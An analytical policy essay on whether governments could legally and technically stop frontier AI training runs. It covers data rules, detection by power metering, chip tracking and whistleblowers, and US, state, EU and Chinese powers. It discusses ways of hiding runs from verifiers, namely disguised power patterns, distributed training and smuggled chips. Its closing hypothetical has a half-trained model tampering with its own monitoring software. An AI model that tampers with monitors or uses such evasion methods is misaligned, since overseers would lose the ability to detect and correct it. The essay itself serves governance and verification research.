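Villasenor called the argument "good (though untested)". Its first premise is well established. The second depends on the copyright cases, and a win for OpenAI would make it true of far more datasets. The third has some support from *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the US Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of pharmacy records for marketing. However, judges could still see training as an industrial process that happens to use text.

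The fourth premise is the weakest when the law is a compute cap. A cap applies equally whether the training data is poetry or chemistry, and the developer can still read, copy and train on any of that data in a smaller run. Courts usually defer more to the government when a law restricts conduct regardless of what anyone is saying. A law that banned training on particular subjects would be much easier to challenge, so Villasenor's argument is probably a bigger threat to data rules than to the moratorium he opposed.

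The closest court test so far is xAI's challenge to AB 2013, though it does not decide whether anyone has a right to train. The company claims that the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. MLex (2026) reported that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026, finding that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* predicted a decision later in the year. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On* defends the law as equivalent to an ingredient label, a kind of disclosure that courts have often upheld.

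Scholars have mostly argued about what models produce. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Volokh, Lemley and Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects AI output, partly because users have a right to receive it. Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). If Salib is right, a right to train would be harder to defend, since training would be a step towards producing something the First Amendment doesn't cover.

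### A developer with only licensed and synthetic data

Suppose that Northfell stops using scraped text. It signs contracts with publishers and fills the gaps with synthetic data, meaning text that AI models generate. It now faces little risk from copyright suits, and its public summary is short.

Licensing alone probably wouldn't supply enough text. If an average book is 130,000 tokens long, the works in the *Bartz* settlement total about 63 billion tokens, or 0.4% of Northfell's 15 trillion. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, argues that licensing at internet scale is impossible. Creative Artists Agency, a talent agency, and others argued in a brief to the same court that training licences are workable, according to Hendrix. Both could be right, since a market for valuable archives can exist without one for billions of web pages.

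Synthetic data weakens the constraint. Northfell can have an existing model rewrite licensed text, invent exercises and work through problems. Much of the text used in reinforcement learning also comes from the model being trained. If the law also required the older model's training data to be licensed, Northfell would have far less to work with, but a regulator would have to trace data through several generations of models. If the law exempted older models, companies that already owned strong ones would have an advantage over newcomers.

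Rules on training data also might not make the model safer. A model trained on licensed virology journals could learn more about dangerous pathogens than one trained on the same amount of ordinary web text.

### Removing hazardous biology texts

A rule on the content of training data looks more promising. Before training, a developer would have to run software over its dataset to find and remove documents that could help someone make a biological weapon.

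O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Filtering made the models much worse at answering questions about biological threats, with no measurable loss in unrelated abilities. The effect persisted through further training on up to 300 million tokens of relevant biology text. That matters most for models with published weights, where safeguards added after pre-training are easy to remove. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model with a search tool could get back some of what the filter removed.

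Even a filter with low error rates makes many errors on a large dataset. Suppose one token in 100,000 of Northfell's dataset is hazardous, or 150 million tokens in all. A filter that catches 99% of them misses 1.5 million. If it also wrongly removes 1% of everything else, Northfell loses 150 billion harmless tokens, about a thousand for every hazardous one. Some of those would come from papers that help researchers make vaccines. The run would shrink by only about 1%, so the rule would barely limit the amount of training.

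Lawmakers would also have to define "hazardous" without showing terrorists which material to look for, and answer the First Amendment argument against a rule that singles out a subject. Even so, a filtering requirement is the only data rule here that directly addresses a catastrophic risk, and it would make sense as a condition for releasing a model's weights.

Rules on training data would do much less to prevent loss of human control. The relevant skills, such as programming, planning and persuasion, also make a model useful, and developers increasingly build them through reinforcement learning. They don't come from any small set of documents. To address that risk, a legislature would have to limit compute or capabilities directly.

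## Detecting a forbidden training run

A limit on training compute has little force if a developer can break it unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. The verifier must confirm that declared training happened as described and stayed within the rules, and must rule out undeclared training, whether on known computers or at hidden sites.

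The difficulty of detecting a forbidden training run depends largely on who is checking whom. A government that checks its own companies can demand their records, question their staff, send in inspectors and fine anyone who lies. When states check each other, the suspect may be a government that controls the data centres, the police and perhaps the chip factories. It can help a company cheat and keep employees quiet, and it will not want foreign inspectors to copy model weights or walk around its military sites. Baker and colleagues note that commercial security technology usually depends on trusting some party, such as the chip designer or the cloud provider. In a treaty between rivals, all of these parties might be colluding against the verifier.

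### The case that nobody can police a ban

John Villasenor's 2023 commentary for Brookings and Koonin's 2026 paper make much the same argument against a ban on large training runs. Put together, it goes like this:

1. Officials can police a ban only if violations leave traces that they can find.
2. Training has no distinctive physical signature.
3. Its main inputs, data and computing power, are easy to get and have countless lawful uses, so having them proves nothing.
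4. The necessary knowledge is already published.
5. Therefore officials cannot police a ban, unless an insider comes forward.

Koonin and Villasenor both contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Koonin puts biological weapons between the two, because companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen orders for dangerous sequences. Koonin sees no equivalent for AI: "a credit card and a cloud account will suffice", and from outside, training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers looks just like forecasting the weather. Villasenor expected the US government to fall back on asking companies and universities to certify their own compliance, and saw no easy way even to list whom to ask.

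Supporters of verification accept the fourth premise but reply that a large run requires more than knowledge. It also needs thousands of specialised chips, which very few factories can make. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Three companies make that memory, and only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

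Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Villasenor's list would therefore be fairly short if it had to include only organisations capable of a very large training run.

### Which runs could a developer hide?

Whether the sceptics are right depends on the size of the run. The European Commission's chip-based method, turned around, gives the number of chips it needs:

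n = C / (p × u × t)

where C is training compute, p is the peak speed of one chip, u is the share of that speed achieved and t is the running time in seconds. Suppose that each chip can do 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and achieves 40% of that for 100 days. It then contributes about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

The power draw is less certain. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten use a lower figure of about 10 megawatts (MW) for 10,000 H100s. The table covers both estimates and assumes a rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

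| Training run | Chips | Power | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP in 100 days | 29,000 | 29–41 MW | $139 million |
| 10^26 FLOP in a year | 7,900 | 8–11 MW | $139 million |
| 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days (Northfell's existing model) | 1,800 | 1.8–2.5 MW | $9 million |

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW. Above that size, a data centre has cooling equipment far too large for an ordinary building of its size. At 1 MW, the equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. They cite an image classifier that found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample is tiny, and intelligence agencies can presumably do better.

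On these figures, the 29,000-chip run would be difficult to hide and the 1,800-chip run fairly easy. Spreading the large run over a year would bring it close to the limit of detection, though a company racing its competitors would be unlikely to accept the delay. A government that deliberately concealed a site would be more likely to escape detection. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips in that case, although sites near the upper end would be hard to hide.

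Koonin's example of a 70-billion-parameter model is the same size as Northfell's, so Koonin is roughly right about the physical traces of a run that size. But few people could put $9 million on a credit card, and the cloud company would have a record of more than four million chip-hours.

The sceptics' case gets stronger over time. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed sixfold a year, a capability that takes 29,000 chips today will take 1,800 in about eighteen months. A lower cap also reduces the number of chips, and does so immediately. Under the 10^24 FLOP cap in one treaty proposal, the verifier has to look for clusters of about 290 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that as clusters shrink, the search for hidden sites will be the first part of verification to fail.

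### Layers of verification

Most proposals use satellite images only as a supplement. Baker and colleagues want several largely independent layers, so that a cheat who gets past one can still be caught by another. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to use, where "near-term" means that a mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The table combines these ratings with the assessment by Baker and colleagues.

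| Layer | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chip tracking | Near-term for a registry and for software that checks location | Chips sold before tracking began |
| Reports from cloud providers | Usable now; customer identity checks are near-term | Data centres that companies run for themselves |
| Data-centre inspection | Usable now for visits; sensors and network taps need more work | Sites that inspectors don't know about or can't enter |
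| On-chip mechanisms | Need research and development | Weak security, and millions of older chips |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Usable with little preparation | Small, loyal teams |
| National intelligence | Already in use | Evidence that is hard to share with other states |

Chip tracking would follow each new chip from the factory to its data centre and then to its destruction, with inspectors checking random samples. Software could confirm a chip's location by timing its reply to a coded message from a trusted server. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is at most 150 kilometres from the server. Ansari cites an estimate that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

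The chips already sold are the bigger problem. Of the 20.2 million AI chips in Epoch AI's data, researchers traced 15.7 million to the company that owns them. They identified sites housing only 15% of the total, though they looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. If those were as fast as the chips in the example, they could do about 35 runs of 10^26 FLOP at the same time. Most of them probably sit in small batches with ordinary businesses, but a state could not be certain that a rival was complying.

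Cloud companies already record who rents which chips and for how long, for billing. A regulator could require them to report when a customer's chip-hours approach the legal limit, without seeing the customer's code or data. President Biden's 2023 order took a step in this direction by requiring reports on computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, which is 100,000 of the chips in the example. A 29,000-chip cluster would have been well below that threshold, so only the order's separate rule on training runs could have covered it.

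Inspectors at a known data centre still have to work out what its chips are doing. The claim that training has no physical signature looks weakest here. In large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, and power use rises and falls with this cycle. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect the pattern at a site supposedly doing only inference. The meter needed only two readings a second. In five-minute samples, their method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator did not try to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of samples without training.

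At a 1% false-alarm rate, an innocent data centre would set off about three false alarms a day, because a day has 288 five-minute periods. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the samples over a whole day and limited false alarms to about one innocent site in a thousand. They also tried eight ways of disguising the training. The most effective one escaped detection in 73% of the five-minute samples, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, this disguise raised the compute needed to train an equally good model by 93%. At that rate, Northfell would need 193 days instead of 100.

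These results are encouraging, but they have major limitations. The power data came from a simulation, because companies don't share real measurements from large sites. The experiment on the cost of hiding a run used a model with only 30 million parameters, and untested disguises might work better. Some ordinary computing also rises and falls regularly, so an alarm would justify only a closer look. And if a site may lawfully do some training, the meter alone can't show whether a run is over the limit.

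Inspectors could check the size of a declared run if the developer saved copies of the model at intervals during training. They would pick some stretches at random and repeat them on computers they trust, to see whether they get the same result. Researchers have found ways to fake such records, and the tests to catch the fakes are incomplete. Network taps, which record the data passing between chips or in and out of a cluster, are at a similar stage. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the connection between a data centre and the outside world, which is simpler than monitoring every chip. The method does not help with undeclared data centres.

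In theory, on-chip mechanisms would be the most exact way to detect a forbidden training run. A chip could count its own operations, keep a signed record of what it ran, or slow drastically unless a regulator renewed its licence. Nvidia's H100 already has operation counters, but Nvidia designed them for finding faults, and they have little protection against falsification by the chip's owner. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop secure versions, and another four years before enough data centres have them. Existing chips might never be secure enough, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

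If inspectors can't tell what the chips in a building are doing, they can insist that the owner switch them off. This is a crude alternative, but it needs none of this technology, because it is much easier to check that the chips have no power. It also stops all the useful work the chips were doing, so better monitoring would make a limit easier to accept.

### People who know about the run

Villasenor makes an exception for whistleblowers, and it may be a large one. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

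1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%

With a team of 20, the chance falls to 18%. In practice, the chances also aren't independent, since a government running a secret project would pick people it trusts and watch them closely. Baker and colleagues add that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. They recommend protected reporting, financial rewards, and regular meetings between employees and inspectors. Most of these measures are much easier to arrange in a country that isn't trying to suppress the reports.

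Intelligence agencies can work without the suspect's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies instead of finding them itself. Smaller states would have to rely on larger ones for such intelligence, and might reasonably doubt evidence whose source they aren't allowed to see.

The available detection methods are probably good enough for a domestic law with a limit around 10^26 FLOP. A company would have to hide tens of thousands of chips from its suppliers, its electricity company and its own staff, and its managers would risk prosecution. Koonin's doubts about restraining other countries are harder to answer because, as Ansari finds, the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature. But states have sometimes accepted intrusive checks without trusting each other. Under the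 START treaties, which cut their nuclear arsenals, the United States and Russia let each other's inspectors into some of their most sensitive sites.

### Distributed training and smuggled chips

Large training runs have usually taken place in one data centre or a few close together, because the chips have had to exchange huge amounts of data. Newer methods let the chips communicate much less often. Ansari reports that start-ups have used ordinary internet connections to train models with up to 10 billion parameters across several continents. It isn't clear whether models trained this way can match the most capable ones, but frontier developers are also publishing research on these methods.

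If distributed training works at large scale, satellite images and power records become much less useful, since each site might look unremarkable. A developer could also split the work between several cloud companies, so a regulator would have to combine their reports. But the developer would still have to buy or rent 29,000 chips in total, or more if the distributed method is less efficient. Chip tracking and whistleblowers therefore still work when the search for large buildings fails. Verifiers could also lower the size threshold for monitoring clusters, but they would then have to inspect many more universities and small businesses.

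Smuggled chips are hard to trace because they have no reliable sales records, even though they may be sitting together in one place. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) warns that governments might also build up secret stocks before a ban takes effect, or refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Even an honest government would then struggle to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that favours an international halt, recommends requiring location checks on new chips now. Governments could also encourage small customers to rent computing power from large data centres instead of buying chips. Both measures would make a later limit easier to police, though neither stops any training.

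Smuggling chips and scattering them over many small sites would make a training run harder to detect than doing either alone, because there would be few sales records and no conspicuous building. Verifiers would mostly have to rely on informants and intelligence, and hope that the project stayed too small or too slow to matter.

### Why training is easier to police than use

Policing the use of a model is a different problem from policing its training, because running a model takes far fewer chips. If each of Northfell's 70 billion parameters takes up two bytes, the model is 140 gigabytes and fits in the memory of two H100s, whereas training it took 1,800 chips for 100 days. Barnett puts the largest openly available models at about a terabyte, which would fit on 13 H100s.

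A ban on training has to cover large clusters for the months a run takes, whereas a ban on using a dangerous model would have to cover every small cluster that could run it, for as long as anyone had a copy. Most of the layers described above were designed for thousands of chips, and Baker and colleagues think only on-chip mechanisms and network taps might cover small-scale use.

The difference is smaller for harms that require running many copies of a model. Serving millions of users takes large data centres, and replacing a company's research staff with AI might too. But a few chips could be enough to run a model that helps someone with a biological weapon.

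A government also can't solve the problem by ordering the developer to delete the model. Training normally produces many copies, because developers spread the model over many chips and regularly save its parameters in case something goes wrong. A single portable drive can hold a terabyte, and inspectors who watch one being erased can't establish that no other drive holds a copy. Even a complete log of the training computers wouldn't rule out another copy, since their owner might have found a way to extract the parameters without creating a log entry.

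A court can still order a company to delete a model, as regulators have done, and punish the company if a copy turns up later. But a rival state would want proof of deletion in advance, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. If a limit is meant to keep a dangerous model from existing, verifiers have to catch the run before it finishes. In the 10^26 example, they have 100 days.

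## Who has the legal power to stop a training run

A regulator who discovers a dangerous training run in progress can do little without the legal power to stop it. Governments more often have the power to demand information about a model and to block its release. The table shows which powers each government held in December 2026.

| Government | Demand information | Block or withdraw a release | Stop training |
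|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Mostly by agreement with companies | In practice yes, through export controls, on disputed authority | No clear power |
| California | Yes | No | No |
| New York | Yes, mainly from January 2027 | No | No |
| European Union | Yes, including access to the model | Yes, within the EU market | No express power |
| China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Yes | Nothing express in its AI rules, but broad security laws |

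Power over releases also gives a government some influence over training. A company might decide against a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which costs more than $100 million, if it expects a government to keep the model off the market. But the threat of a blocked release is much weaker against a company that wants the model mainly for its own research.

### Why no US agency clearly has the power

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The Food and Drug Administration can keep unsafe medical software off the market, the Federal Trade Commission can pursue companies that deceive their customers, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports. None of these powers fits training well, because a company training a model in its own data centre hasn't yet sold, advertised or exported it. That is why Villasenor found no agency with clear authority in 2023.

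President Biden's order later that year used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era statute on industrial supplies, to make developers report their largest runs. The order gave no official the power to block a run. The same statute lets a president put defence work ahead of other contracts, so in theory a president could fill a company's data centre with government work and leave no room for the run. That would be a very strained use of the statute, which expires unless Congress keeps renewing it.

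An agency that tried to ban training under an older, more general law would probably lose in court. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of major economic and political importance. Whether to halt frontier training would almost certainly be such a question.

Congress itself has much broader power. The Constitution's Commerce Clause lets it regulate interstate and foreign commerce, which the courts have read to include local economic activity that substantially affects the national market. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Supreme Court upheld a federal limit on how much wheat a farmer could grow, even though some of the wheat never left the farm, because many farmers doing the same would together affect the price. But in 1995 the Court struck down a federal ban on possessing guns near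 schools, which it did not regard as economic activity. A training run that uses thousands of imported chips to build a product for sale worldwide is much closer to the wheat case. Congress could therefore very probably cap training compute, if the cap also survived the First Amendment argument about training data.

Two bills from July 2026 show how Congress might use this power. Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) ties most of its definitions to "interstate or foreign commerce" and covers companies that have only begun to train a frontier model. Large developers would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. The framework would have to explain how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally. The Commerce Department could raise the bill's compute threshold by regulation, but the same provision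 does not let it lower the threshold as training methods improve.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down an AI system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Developers would also have to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems. The announcement mostly discusses deployed systems that go wrong, so the Act would be harder to apply to a half-trained model. A court might well have to decide whether such a model counted as a "system".

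### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the test to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models".

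The order also told agencies to design a voluntary framework for these models. A developer could let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, and could work with the government to choose those partners. Under section 3(c), this part of the order may not be read as authorizing mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for developing or releasing models, so the order gives nobody the power to stop a training run.

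The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order. Developers could decline to take part, the definition of a covered model could be too narrow, and 30 days might not be enough to find the risks. The order also concentrates on cybersecurity, so it would not clearly cover a model that might help someone make a biological weapon but was useless to hackers.

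Still, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rejected a mandatory system but built the "scaffolding" for one, because regulators would need a way to measure when a model has become dangerous. Officials finished the framework in August but had not made it public when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. The administration later declined to give key documents about it to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

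### How export controls took two models offline

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected organisations working on cyber defence. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone.

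The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department tell a single company, immediately and privately, that it now needs a licence to export something. The government had used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, the letter was the first time it had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards that made it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described this as the makings of a cyber weapon and accused Anthropic of refusing to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every older and weaker model the company tested, including its own Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

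Whatever the danger, the legal basis was shaky. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains the main difficulty:

1. The department can restrict exports of technology. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.
2. A user who types a question into Fable gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights, design or source code.
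3. The department's own earlier guidance treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and held that merely potential access to technology doesn't amount to a release.
4. Using Fable is therefore probably not a release of the technology behind it, and the department had no authority to cut off foreign users in the United States on that theory.

The government's best reply is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train a good copy of Fable on its answers, access to the answers may be nearly as valuable as access to the weights. But in a similar case, the deemed-export rule doesn't cover the version of a program that a computer runs, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein mentions another possible theory, that some of the answers are controlled technology because they help people build cyberweapons. That theory supports a ban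 on dangerous answers better than a ban on the whole model.

The letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the controls already covered it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

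No court ruled before the dispute ended. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable returned the next day with a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to important new models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power.

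Export controls can also cover some training work. A model's weights are clearly technology, so the department could stop a company from sending them abroad or letting foreign staff handle them. This could badly slow a run at a laboratory that employs many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warns that it might also remove the people best able to make the model safe. But there is no export if American staff train a model in an American data centre and keep the weights there.

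### Does this amount to licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October Lawfare article. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Conner argues at length that the administration now decides what standards the strongest models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can use them. The framework is voluntary on paper, but every developer saw what happened to Anthropic.

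The best evidence for this is OpenAI's later release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the new model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and made clear that OpenAI had planned a wider launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank well to the right of Conner's, also describes the system as involuntary preapproval.

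Conner is right about the practical effect on releases, at least for these two companies. A company that must get an official's agreement before a full launch is in much the same position as one that needs a licence. But a normal licensing law would also state the conditions, set a deadline for an answer and allow the company to appeal against a refusal. Here the conditions are secret, and a court might take away the power behind them. In June, the government reportedly had no plans to apply the same controls to other models with similar cyber skills, which suggests case-by-case pressure more than a settled system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* similarly describes the order as part of a style of government that depends on broad executive discretion.

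The "licensing," if that is the right word, applies to releases. Neither the order nor the letter required Anthropic or OpenAI to ask permission before starting a new training run.

### California and New York

American states don't need a specific grant of power in the Constitution to regulate, so California could in principle ban large training runs on its territory, though it hasn't. Its SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, imposes publication duties and some other duties more closely related to a training run in progress.

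Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include theft of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Employees whose job is to assess or manage these risks can report a serious danger to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

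Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. Failing to follow its own published framework is a violation, so a developer that promises there to halt training under certain conditions takes on some legal risk if it continues. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to make that promise, and it doesn't give any official the power to order a halt.

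New York came closer to restricting the release of models. The RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version dropped the ban. The amended law also gives no one the power to stop a training run. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee the developers. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law's main duties start on 1 January 2027.

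If a state banned large runs, a developer could train in another state. The ban would also face challenges under the Commerce Clause, which limits how far states can burden commerce beyond their borders, and it would be subject to the continuing dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws.

### The European Union

The EU has the most complete set of written powers in the table. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will meet the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, which can be before training ends. It must then test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply.

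A code of practice published in July 2025 explains one way to comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company can legally refuse, but it then has to show the Commission that it complies in some other way.

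The safety chapter covers training directly in a commitment that signatories will continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the closest European rules come to a duty to stop a dangerous run, but the developer makes that judgement and sets much of the standard for it.

The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, question a developer and evaluate the model itself, through the company's software interface or with deeper access such as the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before August, the Commission had to negotiate for access. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports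 that on 1 June the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic to examine Mythos.

It is uncertain whether any of this applies to a training run in progress. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But developers must address risks from a model's development as well as its use, and the Commission's guidelines treat a model's life as starting with its large pre-training run. The Commission could therefore argue that a company planning to sell a model in Europe must make the training safe too. It would have a much weaker case against a company that never planned to sell the model there.

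### China

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. In practice, officials test chatbots before allowing them to launch, and much of the testing concerns political content. Regulators can ask about the source and amount of training data, and can suspend a service that breaks the rules.

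China's rules license the release of generative AI, but they do not cover most training. They exempt organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size before it registers anything.

Other Chinese laws are much broader. Under the Data Security Law of 2021, the government can review any data processing that may affect national security, and its decision is final. Training a model is data processing on a huge scale, so officials could plausibly use this law to stop a run, though it wasn't written for that purpose. They can also summon a company's executives for a formal talk and tell them what to change. A Chinese developer would be unlikely to dispute the regulator's interpretation of the law.

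On 3 November 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to 凤凰网. Training is part of that life cycle, so the new rules may cover it directly. Whether anyone gains the power to halt a run will depend on the text of the legislation, because safety standards alone would not grant it.

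### One dangerous run

Suppose Northfell, the invented company, is based in California, earns more than $500 million a year, sells its models in Europe and has signed the EU's code. It drops its earlier plan and begins a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP, large enough for all the laws above to apply. One Monday in December 2026, its safety staff find that the half-trained model has been tampering with the software that monitors it. They think continuing is dangerous, but their managers disagree and let the run go on.

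The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could ask to test the model, but Northfell could refuse. The department could send an export-control letter by Friday barring foreign staff from accessing the weights, but American staff could keep working. A call from the White House might well be more effective, since OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 after only a request, but Northfell would have no clear legal duty to comply.

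California law would protect safety staff who went to the attorney general. The tampering may count as a critical safety incident, in which case Northfell would have 15 days to report it, and the run would use much more compute in that time. The attorney general could also sue if Northfell's framework promised a halt in these circumstances. At $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $278 million, so a single $1 million penalty would add less than half a percent to its cost. The attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order under the general law of public nuisance, but would need to prove that an unfinished model posed an imminent danger. New York could do almost nothing that week, because the main duties under its law would not yet have taken effect.

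The European Commission could demand Northfell's records and ask for access to the model. It could point out that Northfell had promised to continue only if it judged the risks acceptable, and warn that it might keep the finished model out of Europe. It would have to hear Northfell's side before imposing a fine, and that process would take much longer than a week. If Northfell gave up the European market, most of this pressure would disappear.

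China could do nothing directly to stop an American company's training run in California. Chinese officials could probably stop a run at a laboratory in Beijing within days, whether or not any law mentioned training.

The result in California depends heavily on the size of the run. If Northfell had kept to its earlier, smaller plan and stayed below SB 53's threshold, that law would not require it to report the tampering, and its safety staff would have to rely on the state's ordinary whistleblower rules.

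## Why legislatures have not limited training

No official clearly had the power to stop Northfell's run, because no legislature had granted it. Koonin argues that restraint on AI development probably cannot be sustained politically. The lack of a law allowing officials to stop training runs is some evidence for this, but bills also fail for reasons that can change, such as one governor's veto.

### Three explanations

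One explanation is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described about half a century ago. A new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it. By the time the harms are obvious, controlling it has become slow and expensive. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* applies this to AI and suggests that no major jurisdiction had imposed a ban because the threat didn't seem immediate or because a ban might only push the research elsewhere. Governments negotiated the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, but AI had caused nothing comparable.

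Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible and reversible. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) similarly recommends that governments avoid overregulating AI in the short term but build up their ability to act. For training limits, that might mean setting up in advance both chip tracking and a legal power to stop a training run.

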